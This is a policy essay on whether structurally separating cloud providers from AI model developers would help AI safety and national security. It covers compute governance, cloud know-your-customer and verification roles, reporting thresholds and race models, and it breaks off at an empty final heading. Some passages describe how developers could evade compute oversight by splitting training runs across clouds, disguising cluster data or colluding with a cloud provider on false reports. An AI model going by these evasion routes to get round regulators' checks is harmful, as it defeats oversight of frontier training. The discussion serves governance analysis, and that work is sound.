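# AI safety and national security arguments for and against separating the AI stack

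## What separating the AI stack would mean

Structural separation bars a company from owning specified lines of business together. The United States has used it many times. For example, a 1906 law kept railroads out of coal mining, and a 1933 law kept commercial banks out of the securities trade. In the past few years, competition scholars and think tanks have proposed it for artificial intelligence, where a few companies own the data centres, the AI models that run in them and many of the products built on those models. The proposal began as an antitrust idea about prices, innovation and fair dealing. But separation could also affect AI safety and national security, and informed people disagree about whether it would help or harm each.

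### The layers and their owners

Writers on AI policy usually describe the industry as a stack of four layers, each dependent on the ones beneath it. Chip designers such as Nvidia supply specialised processors. Cloud companies install these processors in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Developers use compute to train and run models. Application makers turn the models into chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces ChatGPT through these layers. The chatbot is an application powered by OpenAI's GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres.

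Three companies, known as hyperscalers, dominate the cloud layer. Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, puts Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) reported shares of 31%, 24% and 11% for the last quarter of 2024, so Google has gained a little while the other two have slipped. All three also own something in every other layer.

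| Company | Chips | Cloud | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Nova | Alexa, online shop |
| Microsoft | Maia, Cobalt | Azure | in-house MAI models | Office, GitHub, Copilot |
| Google | Tensor Processing Units | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, Maps, Android |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft differ more than the table suggests. Google's Gemini is among the leading models, whereas Amazon and Microsoft have relied heavily on models from outside firms. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8% (cited in Ramzanali and Rajan). In June, Sweezy (2026) reported in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft is trying to reduce its reliance on outside models by developing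 its own frontier models. Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, now also rents out compute and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave.

OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies, but the hyperscalers own parts of both. Microsoft held a 27% stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 (Lahiri, 2026, *Microsoft Locks In 20% Of OpenAI's Revenue Until 2032*). Amazon has since invested $50 billion in OpenAI and built a stake of roughly 5% (Insider Monkey, *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times of 31 July 2026). Microsoft's percentage may now be lower because new shares dilute existing ones.

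Under the contract terms with Microsoft that OpenAI published in October 2025, API products that OpenAI developed with third parties had to run exclusively on Azure. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it could now serve all its products on any cloud, so older accounts of an Azure monopoly are out of date. Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, normally gets new products first, and keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, though the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue through 2030, now up to a cap, according to Quartz (2026), citing CNBC. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) describes a company filing which reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

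All three hyperscalers have invested in Anthropic. By 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and become its primary cloud provider, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had paid at least $2 billion for a stake of about 14%. By January 2026 Microsoft and Nvidia had also invested. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition agency, studied Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Ramzanali notes that it found features that usually go with acquisitions, including equity, revenue sharing, exclusivity rights, spending commitments and shared information. Any separation rule therefore has to specify whether it treats partial ownership as ownership.

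### Where the cut could fall

The AI Now Institute, in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, lists several ways to separate the AI stack. Lawmakers could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt to their own tasks. Google would then have to choose between Google Cloud and Gemini, and Amazon between AWS and Nova. Lawmakers could instead make the big technology companies divest their cloud businesses. AWS would become an independent company, and Amazon could keep its shop, its Alexa assistant and its models.

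A rule that kept model companies out of other AI markets would affect OpenAI and Anthropic most. ChatGPT and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, are applications, and the companies might have to sell them, depending on how the rule defined a market. AI Now's list also includes a ban on chip designers investing in AI developers. Nvidia is the obvious target, but Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips too, so a ban read literally would also cover their stakes in AI developers. AI Now extends the idea below the stack, to technology companies that own energy companies.

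### The Vanderbilt blueprint

Most advocates name a form of separation but don't draft a bill. Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy group, wrote a sample bill. Its clauses show how much the effect of separation would depend on the drafting.

The bill would split the cloud business. Cloud companies sell three kinds of service: infrastructure (raw servers, storage and networks), platforms (ready-made environments in which customers run their own programs) and software (finished programs, such as online email). Ramzanali puts infrastructure and platform services on one side, because the industry markets them together and both AI and finished software depend on them. AI models, AI applications and finished software go on the other side. Starting twelve months after enactment, no company that offers infrastructure or platform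 services could own a business on the other side. The bill also counts a cloud provider's parent company as a cloud provider, so Amazon could not comply by moving AWS and Nova into different subsidiaries. A cloud provider could still use AI to improve its own operations.

Under the bill, one company controls another if it holds 25% of the shares, has a right to 25% of the profits, or can appoint 25% of the directors. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI would cross that threshold. A smaller stake could also be illegal, because the bill forbids any "beneficial interest", which means access to competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect strategic decisions. Whether Amazon's 5% stake in OpenAI gives it either would depend on the terms of the investment. A contract to supply compute, however large, would stay legal as long as it gave the cloud provider no such access or influence.

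The ban would also prevent a cloud provider's officers, directors, employees and contractors from working at the same time for a business that the provider may not own. A standalone AWS, for example, could not share staff or board members with Amazon. Ramzanali thinks this is necessary to stop information from passing between the two companies.

The bill may cover more than in-house models, because it applies to any line of business that "makes available" an AI model. The hyperscalers run catalogues, such as Amazon's Bedrock, that give customers access to other firms' models. Read literally, the bill would let an independent AWS rent servers to Anthropic but not offer Claude to its own customers. The bill sets no minimum company size. Oracle and IBM, which sell both cloud services and software, would also have to split.

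Private clouds are exempt, so a company that builds data centres only for its own use, as Meta does, may also own models. Ramzanali acknowledges that some vertical integration would survive for this reason. Google could also become vertically integrated again by selling Google Cloud and then building new data centres for Gemini, provided that it rented none of the capacity out.

### Rules that leave ownership alone

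Neutrality and portability rules would let Microsoft keep Azure, its models and its stake in OpenAI, but would regulate how Azure treats its customers. Ramzanali's bill contains both kinds of rules, along with security measures such as a know-your-customer rule, which requires verifying who is renting the machines.

A neutrality rule requires a provider to serve similar customers on equal terms, including its own subsidiaries and partners. The bill would forbid discrimination in access, price and quality of service. It would also ban practices such as volume discounts, free credits, bundles with unrelated products, and the "egress fees" that cloud providers charge customers for moving data out. The Federal Trade Commission found that one hyperscaler had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve a large AI partner. A neutrality rule would make that illegal. Separation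 would remove the hyperscaler's stake in the partner, but an independent cloud provider might still favour its biggest customer, which only a neutrality rule would prevent.

Ramzanali and Rajan want a similar duty one layer up the stack, for companies that sell access to models. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool ran on an Anthropic model by default. After reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off the start-up's access, and Anthropic executives said openly that they did not want to help their chief competitor. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool.

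Portability means a customer can move its data from one provider to another. Interoperability means systems on different clouds can exchange data as they run. With both, a life science company could keep its records on AWS, analyse them with Azure's tools and train a genomic model on CoreWeave's cheaper chips. The Vanderbilt bill would require cloud providers to give customers the necessary interfaces for free.

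### Three companies become six

Ownership and concentration are easy to confuse. Suppose that companies A, B and C each own one cloud and one model developer. Their clouds have 50%, 30% and 20% of the cloud market, and their developers have 40%, 35% and 25% of the model market. A separation law then splits each company into a cloud business and a model developer.

The split turns three owners into six, none of which has a business in both layers. But customers still have only three clouds to choose from, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and three model developers. Competition agencies often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. The split leaves the index unchanged at 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800 for the clouds and 1,600 + 1,225 + 625 = 3,450 for the developers.

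Those figures can change only later, as firms respond. A's former developer might take its business to B's cloud, or a newcomer might enter because no cloud now has its own developer to favour. Two of the developers could just as easily merge.

Google would have to split much as company A does in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic already manage themselves, so separating them from the cloud providers would mainly change who their shareholders are.

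### The law at the end of 2026

No US federal law separates clouds from AI models. The closest attempts were two bills about digital platforms in general, neither of which Congress passed. The Ending Platform Monopolies Act of 2021 would have barred large platforms from owning businesses that give them a conflict of interest, and the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 would have created an agency to enforce a similar ban. Ramzanali thinks both would probably have covered AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. The Vanderbilt bill is sample text with no legal force. Courts can also order a break-up as a remedy in an antitrust case, without a new statute.

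The European Union is closer to acting, though on companies' conduct rather than their ownership. Its Digital Markets Act places duties on large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". In June 2026 the Commission took the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be designated, although neither meets the act's numerical thresholds (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*). It observed that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud. The preliminary finding does not cover Google Cloud. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers* that designation would bring interoperability duties and curbs on lock-in.

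Bloomberg reported in October that the Commission planned to decide in November. On 6 December Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote that two unnamed sources had told Reuters a designation was coming, but that the Commission had announced nothing. After a designation the companies would have six months to comply. Designation alone would not force them to sell anything, because the DMA permits structural remedies only against a gatekeeper that systematically breaks its duties. Portability is further along, because another EU law, the Data Act, bans charges for switching between clouds from 12 January 2027.

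## Cloud providers as a check on AI developers

Governments that regulate AI developers rely mostly on the developers' own reports. A cloud provider could check some of those reports because it knows who rents its machines and how heavily they are used, but a provider that owns the developer would be checking itself. This is the main safety argument for separating cloud providers from AI developers. Its strength depends on how much a provider can see and on where developers would get their compute after a separation.

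### Why compute is easier to govern than algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons for regulating AI through compute. Frontier training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Compute is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it, whereas anyone who gets hold of an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Compute is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and hours of use. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated because a few firms dominate chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the circuits.

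A cloud provider has more control over how its chips are used than a company that sells chips, which has little say after the sale, because the provider keeps the chips and can cut a customer off in the middle of a job.

Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, also describe limits to regulating AI through compute. Some narrow models could be dangerous despite using little compute, and better algorithms reduce the compute that any given ability requires. They warn that compute rules could also expose commercial secrets and concentrate power, so they recommend exempting small-scale computing.

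### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. It compares providers to banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. The scheme would be much smaller than the one for banks, because far fewer companies can host frontier training than can open a bank account.

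As a securer, the provider protects the building, hardware and network, while the customer protects its own software and staff. Heim and colleagues think this stops most opportunistic attackers if both do their part, but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. They suggest higher legal standards for providers that can host frontier training.

As a record keeper, the provider stores information, most of which it already collects for billing. After an accident, investigators could use these records to work out who trained or ran the model. Know-your-customer rules are part of both this role and the next one. Only a few customers are big enough to train a frontier model, so a provider could examine them as closely as banks examine high-risk clients and check who ultimately owns them.

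As a verifier, the provider compares a customer's activity with what the customer has declared. For example, a developer might say that it used its chips to train several small models when it trained one model large enough to need reporting. How many such false declarations a provider could catch depends on the data it has. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and read companies' privacy policies to find out what data providers collected in early 2024.

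| Data | Examples | What it reveals | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | name, address, payment card, IP address | who is renting | often |
| Billing data | type and number of chips, hours of use | the most compute the customer could have used | hardly at all |
| Cluster data | power use, traffic between machines | the type of job and its rough size | yes, but the job probably runs less efficiently |
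| Chip data | how busy the processors and memory are | the same, more precisely | yes, at a similar cost |
| Code and training data | the program, its settings, the data set | what the customer is actually building | the provider normally cannot look |

Frontier training is recognisable because tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular ways and communicate little with the internet. Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise types of AI job from patterns like these, with 95% accuracy on a set of jobs from an MIT computing centre. Heim and colleagues warn that real clouds are messier and that even a 5% error rate may be too high. If a cloud ran 1,000 large jobs, 10 of them frontier training, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of each kind, it would catch nearly all of the 10 but also flag about 50 other jobs.

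Without the customer's code and data, a cloud provider cannot tell which data set went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. It could therefore expose a large secret training run but not determine whether the resulting model was dangerous. Confidential computing, which uses a sealed area on some chips, might help by letting a customer prove one fact about a job, such as a test result, without revealing the rest. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated this method for checking compliance with AI rules in commercial use.

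Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could keep most of its data to itself and report only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. To enforce the rules, it could refuse to start a very large job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. It could also slow a suspicious job or close the account of a developer that broke the rules. Closing an account is easy, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider would have to know which model was running.

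### How many chips make 10²⁶ operations?

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations. An operation is a single calculation, usually an addition or multiplication. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days to reach this threshold, if the chips ran at 34% of their peak speed.

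They do not state the peak speed, but their other numbers imply it. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁴,

or 630 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia's standard peak figure for the H100 is higher, at about 989 trillion for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. With that figure the answer is

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 7,776,000 × 0.34) ≈ 38,000 chips.

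The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would lower the number of chips needed to about 19,000. Either way, very few customers rent enough chips to cross the threshold, which is what Heim and colleagues wanted to show. But a provider that has only billing data doesn't know the utilisation either. To be safe, it would have to assume 100%, and then 13,000 chips could cross the threshold in 90 days even with 16-bit numbers. Many more customers would come under suspicion, so the provider would need the cluster data too.

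### When the provider owns the developer

A cloud provider may not be a neutral check on an AI developer. Heim and colleagues point out that many providers own AI developers or have close ties to them. In such cases, they write, the two companies have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both profit when AI advances quickly.

They want whistleblower protection and more outside scrutiny of these arrangements. In the longer term, they want rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, perhaps as a condition of an operating licence or of access to the best chips. They also suggest limiting the partnerships with the strongest incentives to collude, "including via antitrust law", and note that many industries restrict how a platform's owner may do business on it. Structural separation is the strictest such restriction.

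This argument rests on incentives rather than a known case of false reporting. It is still a good argument, especially for Google, which could make a false report without another company's agreement. Trade secrets are a second reason to want independence. A cloud provider that monitors training runs learns a lot about its customers' methods. Amazon develops its own Nova models, so Anthropic has reason to worry about how closely AWS monitors the chips Anthropic uses. A standalone AWS would have no models of its own to improve, so developers might accept more monitoring from it.

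An overseer would want cloud providers to be few as well as independent. A developer could split a training run among several clouds so that each provider saw only a part that looked harmless. One provider can fairly easily spot a run spread across its own data centres, but several providers would have to pool their data to do so, which Heim and colleagues acknowledge raises antitrust problems.

Oversight through the cloud therefore works best when a few providers host all the frontier developers and own none of them. Separation would directly help only with ownership. Competition advocates usually also want portability rules and new entrants. If these measures spread customers over many clouds, they would make oversight harder because developers could more easily split a training run between providers.

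### Would developers keep renting?

A separation law that exempts private clouds, as the Vanderbilt bill does, would let developers build their own data centres instead of renting from independent providers, leaving no intermediary. The effect on oversight depends on whether a developer already rents its computing. Google now trains Gemini in its own data centres. If a separated Gemini rented from an independent Google Cloud, regulators would gain an outside observer, and if it built private data centres instead, oversight would be no worse than today. OpenAI and Anthropic are the bigger concern because they already rent a great deal from other companies. If separation cut them off from the hyperscalers' investment and they responded by building more data centres of their own, regulators would lose outside observers they have now, however imperfect.

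Even after separation, a developer that rents computing from a cloud provider may have power over that provider. OpenAI already provides a sizeable share of Microsoft's revenue, and the same contract would be a larger part of the business of a smaller, standalone Azure. OpenAI can also use other clouds, which makes a threat to leave more credible. Similarly, Arthur Andersen did not own Enron, but it earned large fees as Enron's auditor and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

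Separation removes the profit that a cloud provider makes as a shareholder in an AI developer, but not as its supplier. The remedy for this remaining conflict of interest is to supervise the providers. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, licences and a register of who owns advanced chips, which inspectors could compare with the machines a provider declares. But a regulator with these powers could also supervise an integrated company, which weakens the case for a break-up.

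### Supervising in-house compute without a break-up

Heim and colleagues designed their scheme to cover companies that use their own compute internally, so it would apply to Google's work on Gemini even though no outside customer is involved. For in-house compute, they suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a more detailed proposal, in which each developer would keep a database of all the compute it uses, measured in chip-hours. The entry for each job would record who ran it, on which chips and for what purpose. The company would then publish how much of its compute went into making AI more capable, as opposed to other uses such as serving customers. Dean and Larsen argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. They think stronger auditing could keep the error at around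 6% even against such a company.

Developers could also allow outside scrutiny. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also said it planned to host independent evaluators with about as much access as its own risk teams have. Such evaluators could see the code, data and safety tests that a cloud provider cannot. But Anthropic is doing this voluntarily and chose the arrangement itself. A law could require every frontier developer to give such access, whoever owned its data centres.

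Reporting duties of this kind are a serious alternative to separation. They cover private data centres, which separation does not, and they can take effect without years of corporate restructuring. However, they do not provide a second company with its own records. If a developer left a job out of its database, an independent cloud provider's bill for the same chips would show that something was missing.

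### A duty to serve and a duty to refuse

A neutrality rule could conflict with cloud providers' role as enforcers, which includes refusing some customers. The conflict is manageable where the law specifies whom to refuse. Heim and colleagues mention airlines, which must check passengers' identities and deny boarding for specified violations, although they otherwise sell tickets to almost anyone. A neutrality rule could similarly let cloud providers refuse any developer that lacked a required approval.

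Heim and colleagues would also like providers to write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a government. This discretion is harder to reconcile with a strict neutrality rule, because a rejected developer could complain that "safety" was a pretext for helping a competitor. An integrated provider might well have such a motive. An independent one would have less reason to favor a particular developer, so separation and discretionary enforcement are more compatible than they first appear. The provider would still need to apply the same published conditions to everyone.

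### Privacy and the Constitution

Customers store secrets in the cloud because they expect the provider not to look at them. Even data about power use and network traffic can reveal something about a customer's work. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a few large companies, and that laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation protect personal data much more strictly than company data.

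Foreign customers have more to worry about, since the US government may demand the records that a US provider keeps. Heim and colleagues note that US intelligence orders gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. If monitoring made American clouds less trustworthy, some developers would move to countries with weaker rules, where the scheme would no longer cover them.

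There are also constitutional objections in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, does not protect a customer's bank records. Billing records at a cloud company look similar. However, *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) generally requires police to get a warrant for a person's detailed phone-location history, even though a phone company holds it. A developer could argue that a minute-by-minute record of its chip use is more like the location history. That argument seems weak for a corporation, because the Court was worried about the intimate details of people's lives.

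Providers could object on their own behalf. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before facing a penalty. A know-your-customer law could avoid this problem by giving providers that chance.

Enforcement also raises a free speech question. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, so a developer might argue that a rule making compute conditional on government approval restrains speech. Separation would make little difference to these objections because they concern what the government may demand or forbid, whoever owns the cloud.

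### The law retreats and the threshold weakens

The United States began to build part of this scheme and then stopped. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models. In January 2024 the department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would also have required providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. Critics thought this broader check would do little to stop hackers and would harm privacy and American cloud companies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule.

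California also tried to give cloud providers a role. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who could train the biggest models and to be able to shut down their work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An analysis for the California Assembly describes its successor, SB 53, as much narrower. SB 53 became law in 2025 and requires developers to publish safety information. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but does not require cloud providers to check on their customers.

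That threshold now looks too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes this to rapid improvements in algorithms.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more, which the word "most" allows. But Nesov's rough numbers are not very reassuring. Nesov estimates that if the model Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, newer methods could produce an equally good model with about 10²⁶.

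The disclosure also weakens an argument that Heim and colleagues made about evasion. They assumed that each generation of models would need roughly ten times as much compute as the last. To keep a next-generation model below a compute threshold set just above current models, a developer would then have to split the work among more than ten clouds, which is barely practical. If better algorithms can produce the next generation with the same compute, the developer can stay below the threshold on a single cloud.

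Anthropic's framework of June 2026 proposed a lower threshold, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. It would apply only to developers with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

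The change would be large for cloud providers. By the calculation above, 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,800 H100 chips running for 90 days, compared with 38,000 for 10²⁶. More customers can afford 3,800 chips and more cloud companies can supply them, so a regulator would have to monitor more of both.

Kaplan prefers to rely on more than one measure. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes a proposal in which evaluators would examine what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems they do themselves. Even an independent cloud provider could not learn any of this from its billing records.

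## Whether fewer frontier developers are safer

Many people who work on AI safety worry about racing, where developers cut safety work to beat a rival to a capability or a release, and they expect more of it when there are more competitors. Splitting Google in two would not itself change the number of developers, as the three-company example showed. But separation would change who can get compute and money, which could change that number a few years later.

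### Entrants and lost investors

A cloud provider that owned no developer would have less reason to favour one when allocating scarce chips. A start-up could then compete with Gemini's developer for chips on similar terms, especially if a neutrality rule required it. That should bring some new developers to the frontier, though probably not many. Even with equal access to chips, training a leading model would still cost a great deal while serving one more customer would cost very little, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They think the market for the most capable models therefore tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

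Separation could also reduce the number of developers by cutting off hyperscalers' funding. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, the law professor Barnett (2026) defends the partnerships between hyperscalers and developers as an efficient division of labour, in which hyperscalers supply capital and computing infrastructure and developers supply expertise. Most developers deal with several hyperscalers, which makes it harder for any one hyperscaler to shut out rivals. In Barnett's view, the partnerships lower barriers to entry, so banning them would protect the incumbents that the ban was aimed at.

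Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, accept that AI applications are booming, but argue that an oligopoly controls the underlying technologies and may be holding back innovation. The tens of thousands of new start-ups that Barnett cites would not reassure them, because a start-up that builds on someone else's model still depends on the oligopoly.

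The market leader has changed, as Barnett would expect. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear leader in mid-2023, but by 2025 businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's, according to the Menlo Ventures estimate. However, hyperscalers had funded both companies, so the change also fits the antimonopoly view that a newcomer needs a hyperscaler's backing to compete.

A forced sale of shares would not take back money that the hyperscalers have already invested. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a source of future funding, but they are well known and could look for other investors. Less established developers would have more trouble, as would the model teams inside Amazon and Microsoft, which would have to find new owners or survive alone. In the short run, separation seems more likely to remove second-tier developers than to add frontier ones. Over a longer period,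 it could either increase or reduce the number of developers.

### The cost of supervising each developer

If a regulator had to approve every frontier model before its release, a developer might submit a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case starts from an objective, such as keeping the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The developer might then argue that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an accident. The evidence would include test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much more capable users could make it after release. If the model improved beyond that forecast, the developer would have to write a new case.

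Regulators need people to review safety cases, and Buhl and colleagues list the lack of reviewing capacity among the main obstacles. If three developers each release four models a year, the regulator has 12 cases to review. With eight developers, it has 32 cases to review and eight sets of internal methods to understand. Vipra and Korinek point out that much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed, so large companies can bear it more easily than small ones.

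This is a reason to prefer few developers, but not a very strong one. Reviewers are cheap compared with data centres, and a government could charge each developer for its own review, as the United States does with drug companies. Expertise is harder to obtain than funding. But a regulator that supervises several developers can compare them and notice when one omits a test that the others consider essential.

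A few very large companies may also be harder to supervise because they have more influence over the rules. Vipra and Korinek describe how Google, Microsoft and others lobbied the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models rather than the companies that supply them. Narechania and Sitaraman add that AI companies could gain outsized influence over public information as well as politics. A developer with no close rival also has less need to release its best model quickly, so outsiders may know less about what the model can do.

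Separation would reduce developers' political influence even if their number stayed the same. Alphabet can spend its search profits on lobbying for Gemini, whereas an independent Gemini company would have only its own revenue. The effect would be smaller for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are large companies in their own right.

### How an extra team raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

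In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose every team has chosen the same *s* and one team considers lowering its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning would rise by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to the team, so it would gain ε*se*/μ. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of ruining its own success. The expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so

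*s* = μ/(*en*),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 1/2 and the probability of disaster is 50%. If a team then cut safety by 0.01, it would gain 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and lose 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005, so neither team has a reason to change *s*. If a third team joins, the gain is still 0.005 but the loss falls to 0.01 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0033, because each team is now less likely to win and suffer from its own carelessness. All three cut their precautions until *s* = 1/3, and the probability of disaster rises to 67%.

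| Teams | Disaster, enmity 1 | Disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ and *e*, so these percentages are not forecasts, and the pattern is more useful than the exact figures. At enmity 1, a third team adds 17 percentage points of risk, while a sixth adds only about 3. One new entrant therefore adds much more risk to a market with two or three serious competitors than to a crowded one.

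The formula depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so halving enmity has the same effect as halving the number of teams. Amazon and Microsoft both own shares in OpenAI and in Anthropic, so each profits to some extent whichever of the two wins. Separation would end these shared stakes, which might increase enmity between the developers and so count against separation. The effect is probably small, though, unless the shareholders can influence how fast the developers move.

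In the model, adding teams can reduce the danger. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. When all teams know one another's capability, however, adding teams always increases the danger. This second case is probably closer to today's market, because developers can test one another's released models.

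### Cheap compute from a parent company

Separation would also change what developers pay for compute. Vipra and Korinek note that big technology companies can develop models on their own machines at below-market prices. An independent Gemini would lose this advantage, and OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer expect favourable terms from a cloud provider that was also a shareholder.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt everyone. The parameter α measures how quickly safety improves with compute, β measures how quickly performance improves with compute, and θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system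 safe as its performance improves.

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds start at 4 to 1 (an 80% chance of safety), doubling the compute lowers the odds to about 2.8 to 1 (74%) when θ = 2, but raises them to about 4.8 to 1 (83%) when θ = 0.5. Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical developers respond to one another, so more expensive compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

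Unless θ is low, a small subsidy to one developer tends to reduce safety because it intensifies the race. A huge subsidy tends to increase safety because rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety.

Google's cheap compute has not put its rivals out of the race, since Anthropic and OpenAI both sold more model access to businesses in 2025. Separation would therefore end something more like the small subsidy, and in this model ending that subsidy would often make the outcome safer. However, if θ is only moderately high and one developer is better than the others at turning compute into performance, subsidising that developer can be safer than subsidising nobody. It is hard to say whether Google is that developer.

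Losing a rich parent company could also make a developer more desperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the owners and managers of start-ups probably fear falling behind competitors more than being liable for a rare disaster. If Gemini were separated from Google, its developer might face the same pressure. But having a rich parent doesn't guarantee that a developer will be patient. Vipra and Korinek mention a 2023 directive at Google that required generative AI in every product with more than a billion users.

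### What newer models add

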